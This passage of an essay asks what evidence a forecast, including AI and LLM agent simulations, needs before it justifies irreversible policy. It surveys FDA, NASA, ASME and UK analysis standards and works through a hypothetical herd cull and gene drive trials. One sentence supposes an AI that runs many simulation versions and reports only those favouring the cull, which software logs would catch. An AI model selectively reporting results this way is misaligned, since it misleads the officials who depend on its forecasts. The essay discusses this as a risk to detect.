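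Transmission Zero, a project of Imperial College London and two Tanzanian institutes, has found a way to postpone the decision to release a gene drive. Its researchers are developing the antimalarial change and the drive in separate mosquito strains. Dunning explains in *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m* that they will test the antimalarial change on its own first, and add the drive only if those tests go well. The antimalarial change shortens the mosquitoes' lives, so natural selection should remove it if something goes wrong.

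Duncan's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* reports that the modified mosquitoes blocked local malaria parasites in laboratory tests in Tanzania. Earlier tests elsewhere had used old laboratory strains of the parasite, so this result removed one important doubt. The project's plan allowed for field trials without the gene drive from early 2027. Nation.Africa's *'Gene drive mosquitoes' set for 2029 release to fight malaria* reports that scientists in Tanzania plan the first African trial with a gene drive by 2029.

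This design is good because it provides field evidence about the antimalarial change before anyone takes an irreversible step. But only releasing the drive would show how fast it spreads, whether it enters related species, and how soon mosquitoes become resistant to it.

Connolly and colleagues discuss several ways to reverse a release, such as releasing mosquitoes that resist the drive or a second genetic construct that interferes with it. These are still ideas or laboratory research, and some would mean releasing another self-spreading organism to correct the first, so a regulator shouldn't rely on them yet to reverse a release.

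The same researchers, many of whom develop gene drives, argue that regulators have approved irreversible releases before without requiring isolation or a means of reversal. Between 1981 and 1995, scientists released a South American wasp 125 times across Africa, and it controlled an insect that was destroying cassava. These precedents show that careful assessment can be enough. But the researchers list only successes, and a fair estimate of the risk would also include failures such as the cane toad, which Australians released in 1935 to eat beetles and which is still spreading.

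Governments can also stop a staged programme for reasons that have little to do with test results. In August 2025, the research consortium Target Malaria released modified male mosquitoes that carried no gene drive in Burkina Faso, with approval from regulators and the local villages. According to Target Malaria (2025), the authorities suspended its work a week later and ended the project four days after that. If the mosquitoes had carried a gene drive, the same order might have come too late to stop it from spreading.

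### When a small trial is misleading

A small trial can succeed even if the full policy would fail, because some effects appear only beyond a certain point. If the animals start failing to find mates once fewer than 200 remain, a cut to 400 will go well but won't show what would happen after a cut to 150. The agency would learn more by moving 150 animals to an isolated valley and seeing whether they breed, while leaving most of the herd alone.

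Movement between places can also distort a trial. If hunters clear one valley, animals from the next may wander in, so the herd seems to recover much faster than it would after a cull everywhere. Connolly and colleagues similarly warn that modified mosquitoes could reach the comparison villages. If malaria then fell in both groups of villages, researchers would find little difference between them, even though the drive had worked.

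Researchers can prevent this by choosing an isolated site, but isolation makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. A drive might perform well on a remote island because no unmodified mosquitoes arrive, and then do worse on the mainland. Islands in Lake Victoria might be a reasonable compromise, because they limit mosquito movement and are ecologically similar to the surrounding land. But Connolly and colleagues acknowledge that even an island can't guarantee isolation, since mosquitoes can travel on ships, planes or high winds.

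Small experiments can easily miss rare events. Suppose one mosquito in a million is born with a mutation that makes it resistant to the gene drive. A cage experiment with 1,000 mosquitoes in each of 20 generations has only a 2% chance of producing a resistant one. A wild population of a billion would have about a thousand in a single generation. Natural selection could then spread the resistance, so a drive that eliminated the mosquitoes in every cage could still fail in the field.

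The size of a policy can change how people respond to it. If a government closes one fishing port as a trial, the crews can find work in the next port, and the shops can buy fish from there. The trial may show little unemployment and no change in prices. If the government then closes every port, the crews have no other port to work in. Trying the policy in more ports one at a time wouldn't reveal this, because in each trial the other ports would still be open.

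## What should an AI forecast have to show before it justifies irreversible action?

Before a forecast justifies an irreversible action, it should pass a test in conditions like those the action would create, and people with no stake in the answer should have a real chance to prove it wrong. No existing standard for models requires exactly that. The closest ones, from medicine, spaceflight and the British civil service, share the idea that a model needs more evidence when a decision depends on it more heavily and when a mistake would do more harm.

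### What existing standards require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a medicine. It isn't binding, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. Under it, "model risk" depends on two ratings. Model influence is how much the AI's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do, and how likely that harm is.

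In one of its examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. The company wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk people who could go home instead. Nothing else would inform that choice, so the model's influence is high. Someone sent home by mistake could die, so the consequence of a wrong decision is also high. Together, these make the model risk high.

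In the other example, an AI system checks pictures of vials for the right amount of liquid. A badly filled vial could lead to a wrong dose, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. This lowers the model's influence and brings the risk down to medium, although it doesn't make the AI system more accurate.

As the risk rises, the FDA may ask for more evidence, and the pass marks should be stricter. It recommends that companies plan their tests in advance, test the model on data independent of the data used to build it, and report any departure from the plan. If the results fall short, the company can add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously, introduce safeguards, change the model, or stop using it for that purpose.

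The FDA took the two ratings from V&V 40, an engineering standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) titled *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). The standard, whose 2018 edition is still current, covers physics-based models of medical devices. Users choose how rigorously to check each of 13 factors, two of which concern how closely the tests resemble the intended use. A worked example from ASME (2026) uses a model to find which size of a knee-implant part is the worst case for fatigue testing, and engineers can then test that part in a machine to see whether it breaks.

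NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) draws partly on the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. It rates a model's influence on a decision and the decision's consequences on five-level scales, then combines the two ratings in a grid. A model has "controlling" influence if there is no other information. Models in the six red squares, out of 25, are clear candidates for following the whole standard. Managers have discretion in the nine yellow squares, and there is little pressure to comply in the ten green ones. A simulation that provides the only evidence for a cull that could wipe out a herd belongs in a red square.

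British government analysts follow the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), which calls for more checking when a decision depends heavily on one piece of analysis, when the method is new, and when the public will feel the effects. The person who checks the analysis must never be the person who did it, and one individual must be accountable for each role.

| Standard | Reliance on the model | Harm from an error | At the highest risk |
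|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (draft) | Weight of the AI's output against other evidence | Severity and probability of harm | Full details of the model and strict pass marks |
| ASME V&V 40 | Weight of the model against other evidence | Severity of harm | The most rigorous checks the user has defined |
| NASA | Five levels, from negligible to controlling | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | Compliance with the whole standard |
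| AQuA Book | How heavily the decision depends on the analysis | Financial, legal, operational, political and reputational effects | More checks, or stop unless the client fully understands the risk |

On NASA's influence scale, a model's influence drops from controlling to the next level if credible results from a second model are available, even if nobody has any measurements. For a moderate harm, this moves the decision from a red square to a yellow one. This is a weakness when the scale is applied to AI, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes. A second model shouldn't lower the rating unless its errors are largely independent of the first's.

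None of the four rates reversibility separately. NASA comes closest, because its worst category for equipment includes irrecoverable loss. Apart from that category, a repairable loss can get the same rating as a permanent one of the same size, even though officials can correct the repairable loss and learn from it.

NASA also scores models from 0 to 4 on 11 factors. For the top score in validation, a model must match measurements of the real system across the whole range of conditions in which it will operate. The herd simulation can't get that score from counts between 700 and 900 animals, because the plan would take the herd down to 150. It might still get a 2, which only requires test points somewhere within the range. NASA discourages combining the scores, so good record-keeping can't make up for weak validation. Analysts must report the scores to decision makers, who may still act when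 a score is low.

### Sensitivity auditing and documentation

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change. Andrea Saltelli, a leading researcher in the field, thinks this is too narrow for models that guide policy. In 2013 he and his colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which also examines who commissioned the model, what it leaves out, whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and whether it answers the right question. The European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment recommend sensitivity auditing.

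An ordinary sensitivity analysis of the herd simulation would vary the growth and death rates. That wouldn't show why the goal didn't account for shooting or who set the minimum of 150, so auditors would also ask about both.

Saltelli also objects to the common practice of changing one input at a time. Suppose a model has ten inputs, each with a range of plausible values. All the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never leaves the largest ball that fits inside the cube, and the ball's share of the volume is:

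$$\frac{\pi^5}{5!}\times\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 0.0025$$

The analyst has therefore ignored more than 99% of the combinations. A herd might survive a hard winter, a wolf pack or a shortage of breeding females, but not all three at once, and changing one input at a time would never show this.

Ecologists have standard formats for describing a model. Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced the ODD protocol (overview, design concepts, details) in 2006 so that another team could rebuild a model from its written description. A companion format called TRACE records how the modellers built and tested the model. It has separate entries for how well the model matches the data used to fit it and how well it matches other data, so readers can't easily confuse the two.

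These formats are harder to use when a language model generates the agents' decisions. A rule such as "leave port if the expected catch is worth more than the fuel" takes one line to describe. If a language model generates the fisherman's decisions, the description has to include the exact prompts, settings and model version. Once the model's provider withdraws that version, nobody can rebuild the simulation.

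### Policies that nobody has tried

All these standards compare a model with something that has already happened. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy don't work here, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy a government didn't adopt.

The FDA warns that a model may perform worse if real conditions differ from those in its development data, and recommends monitoring for this when a model stays in use. Monitoring works for a factory that fills vials every day, but an irreversible policy itself changes the conditions, and monitoring may reveal the problem only after it is too late to stop the policy.

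V&V 40 deals with extrapolation more directly, through two factors that cover how closely the tests resemble the intended use. But it is a standard for physics-based models. The metal in a new knee implant obeys the same equations as the metal in an old one, so engineers can reasonably trust a model somewhat beyond its tests. Nobody has equally reliable equations for predicting what happens to a town after its only industry closes.

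NASA (2026) extended its advice to AI in a handbook on the standard, which it considers suitable for AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but less suitable for chatbots. An LLM agent simulation fits both descriptions, because it uses a chatbot's underlying model to predict how real people will behave. NASA also notes that evaluating an AI model may be difficult or impossible if its training data are secret, which is often true even of "open" models. Without those data, an outsider can't tell whether a simulation predicted the response to a past policy or reproduced it from accounts in the training data.

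The standards also don't specify how much evidence is enough to act on a prediction about conditions nobody has observed. They leave that to the judgement of regulators, managers and clients.

### Conditions on the process

Even when a simulation's accuracy is hard to establish, governments could at least control how people build and use it. In a paper for an April 2026 workshop, Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for large LLM agent simulations.

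Officials shouldn't treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result, because the records used to check it may reflect past discrimination. If police have searched one neighbourhood far more than others, for example, a simulation that predicts more crime there will match the arrest figures even if the prediction is wrong. Luo and colleagues want such simulations to have no significant role in policy unless the developers also check them against what members of the group report, involve the group in producing the data, and disclose what the model can't represent.

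The people being simulated should also help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Showing them only the finished results would be token participation. They should then get the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation before officials use it.

The third requirement is accountability. The official record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. Whoever commissions the simulation shouldn't control its validation, and the people affected need a defined way to contest both the simulation and its use.

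These are good proposals, but Luo and colleagues argue for them without testing whether participation makes forecasts more accurate. The stadium project gives some reason to think it would, because anyone who had attended a graduation could have told the researchers about the missing families. However, Luo and colleagues go too far when they count any divergence between the model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People often mispredict their own behaviour, and some have a stake in the answer. A fishing crew may sincerely believe that the cod are plentiful. Researchers should investigate a divergence before concluding that the model is wrong.

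The proposals also conflict with some government practice. The Government Analysis Function tells departments to publish lists of their most important models, but lets them leave out a model if the policy is still under development or if knowing about the model might change people's behaviour. This secrecy may be reasonable for a tax-evasion model. But if a government plans to close an industry, secrecy would prevent the workers from pointing out mistakes while there was still time to correct them.

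### Requirements for four kinds of use

The table below combines elements from the sources in its last column. The grading by reversibility doesn't come from those sources, and no regulator has adopted it.

| Requirement | Exploring ideas | Reversible action | Action costly to reverse | Irreversible action | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions registered in advance | None | Write down the expected result | Publish predictions and pass marks before testing | Also keep an automatic log of every run | FDA; Owen and Bye |
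| Out-of-sample test | None | Past data from similar conditions | Past interventions of the same kind | Past interventions that reached the planned conditions | NASA; Bastani and colleagues |
| Rival model structures | Name one | Run one | Run several, including one from critics | No rival that fits the evidence predicts disaster | Saltelli; Williams and Brown |
| Robustness audit | Change the prompt, model and random run | Also change the main assumptions | Full audit | Full audit by outsiders, including the goal | Ye and colleagues; Saltelli |
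| Independent replication | None | A colleague checks the work | Outsiders rerun the model | Outsiders rebuild it from its description | NASA; the ODD protocol |
| Staged trial | None | The action is the trial | Start with a smaller version | Reach the dangerous conditions without risking the whole | WHO; Williams and Brown |
| Stopping rule | None | Set a review date | Set results that halt the action | Also ensure that halting would still help | Government Analysis Function; Williams and Brown |
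| Responsible person | The analyst | The official who approves it | Also an independent checker | Also a traceable record and a right to contest | Government Analysis Function; Luo and colleagues |

Forecasts that recommend irreversible actions must meet strict requirements because officials can't undo a mistake when later evidence reveals it. The requirements are lighter for reversible actions, since trying the action is often the best test of the forecast. Officials should base the strictness of the requirements on the worst plausible result of the action, whatever the simulation predicts. Otherwise, a simulation that wrongly predicted a quick recovery would face the lighter requirements.

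A forecast must pass every test in its column, because a perfect log doesn't compensate for having no evidence about small herds. NASA discourages combining scores for the same reason. Passing every test still doesn't justify the action by itself, because officials also have to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss.

### The herd plan, test by test

A cut from 800 animals to 150 needs the top grade, because one of the two growth models predicts that a herd of 150 would slowly die out.

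Before any trial, the agency publishes what each model predicts and what result would count as a pass. Software logs every simulation the AI runs. The cull stops if the log shows that the AI tried many versions and reported only the ones that supported the cull.

The agency runs an out-of-sample test on other herds of the species that hunting or disease reduced to about 150. It gives the simulation only what people knew at the time and compares the prediction with what happened. Under the values assigned earlier to each outcome, the cull needs a better than 75% chance of success. If each herd had a 25% chance of failing to recover, eleven herds would all recover only about 4% of the time, so eleven recoveries would be good evidence that the risk is lower. The agency must also search for herds that died out, since people are less likely to have kept records of them. It calls off the cull if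 the simulation predicts recovery for herds that died out, or if there are too few comparable herds to tell.

The pessimistic growth model fits the existing counts as well as the optimistic one, which is enough to stop the cull for now. The cull can go ahead only if new evidence rules out the pessimistic model and any similar ones.

In a **robustness audit**, outsiders vary the assumptions about food, weather and predators, several at a time, and then change the goal. The plan to leave 150 animals already fails when the goal changes, because leaving 600 is better if the animals shot count as losses.

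Ecologists from outside the agency replicate the model from its written description, using their own code and their own reading of the data. The cull stops if their version predicts that a herd of 150 would shrink and nobody can trace that result to an error.

In a staged trial, the agency moves 150 animals to an isolated valley with similar food, winters and wolves. The group needs the same mix of ages and sexes that the hunters would leave behind. The optimistic model predicts about 288 animals after three years, and the pessimistic one about 140, so even a rough count could distinguish those results. Both models predict that the 650 animals that stay will increase in number.

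The agency might set the pass mark at 250. A count of 200 would be well above the pessimistic prediction, but it would still stop the cull because it would show that neither model was right about small herds. A higher pass mark would protect the herd better but reject more good plans, so the agency has to decide which mistake would be worse. A good result from one valley would still be weaker evidence than recoveries in many herds.

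If the plan passes, the agency first cuts the main herd to 400 and waits a year. The optimistic model predicts growth of 72 animals and the pessimistic one 24. Suppose the stopping rule is to halt the cull if measured growth is below 60. With counts typically off by 5%, this rule would halt a safe cull about a third of the time and let an unsafe one continue about a tenth of the time. The valley trial has to come first because the rule can't protect the herd in the last step. Under the pessimistic model, a herd already below 200 keeps shrinking after the shooting stops.

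**Responsible person.** The agency's director signs the decision, and a scientist who doesn't report to the director signs off on the forecast's checks. Hunters, herders and conservation groups see the assumptions in plain language and can contest them before the cull begins. The cull stops if nobody will sign, or if a challenge reveals a mistake the agency can't correct.

On current evidence, the agency shouldn't cut the herd to 150. It could consider a cut to 600, which would kill 200 animals but not threaten the herd. In both models, the herd would be back to about 800 within four years. That plan would need to pass only the tests for an action that is hard to reverse.

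### Would the standard block urgent action?

In an emergency, officials may not have even three weeks for a trial, let alone three years. No model of the 2001 livestock epidemic could have reached the top grade by 23 March, when the government announced the contiguous cull. If waiting would also have caused irreversible harm, a standard that forbade action could have made the outcome worse.

But the standard limits only what a forecast can justify, and a government can have other reasons to act. In 2001, rising case numbers were reason enough to speed up slaughter on infected farms. If the models had not counted as sufficient grounds for the contiguous cull, ministers would have had to defend it on other grounds or postpone it.

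Existing guidance allows for emergencies. The Government Analysis Function accepts that the need for urgent analysis may outweigh the risk of poor quality. When time is short, it tells analysts to deal with the greatest risks first and to tell the client which risks remain. Some of the tests are also quick. A team can register its predictions in an hour and run rival models and a basic robustness audit in a few days.

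A sensible exemption would let officials act on a forecast that has passed only the quick tests, if they list the missing tests publicly and the permission expires after, say, two weeks. To renew it, they would have to show how the registered predictions had turned out. The expiry date would also discourage governments from declaring an emergency just to avoid scrutiny.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. A single irreversible act, such as releasing a gene drive, can be finished before the permission expires. Any standard strict enough to stop bad actions will also sometimes stop good ones. Governments can make that happen less often by testing models before they need them, as the British scientific advisers wanted to do for the next livestock epidemic.

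### Can an agency pass on paper without deciding better?

An agency could fill in every box in the table and still make the decision it had already chosen, because much of what existing standards require is documentation. NASA notes in its software engineering handbook that several requirements in an earlier edition of its modelling standard obliged people only to document what they had done, so those who had done nothing could comply by saying so.

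A checklist can lose its effect, as has happened in surgery. NASA supports its worksheet for modellers by citing a 2009 study by Alex Haynes and colleagues, in which the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals introduced a surgical checklist. But David Urbach and colleagues reported in 2014 that when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, the death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Nearly all the hospitals reported using the checklist, but many staff may have ticked the boxes without changing what they did.

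The best protection is to include tests that the plan can fail, with the pass mark set beforehand and the results judged by someone outside the agency. An agency can write a convincing description of even a bad model, so the tests should depend on outcomes it can't dictate, such as whether the animals in the valley breed. Logs kept by software and replication by outsiders are also harder to fake than a statement that the team considered the uncertainty.

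Outsiders could check whether any forecasts ever fail the standard. Suppose an agency tests 50 forecasts, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance that all 50 would pass is about 0.5%. If they all did, the agency would have to show that its forecasts were unusually good or admit that its tests were too easy. This check works only if agencies publish the plans they reject as well as the ones they approve.

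Testing a model, even honestly, doesn't show whether officials will use it well. Where a person makes the final decision, the FDA recommends evaluating the person and the AI together. A government could do this by giving officials past cases with known outcomes, some with sound forecasts and some with forecasts containing a planted mistake. If the officials approved both kinds equally often, the documentation supplied with the forecasts would not be helping them tell good forecasts from bad ones.
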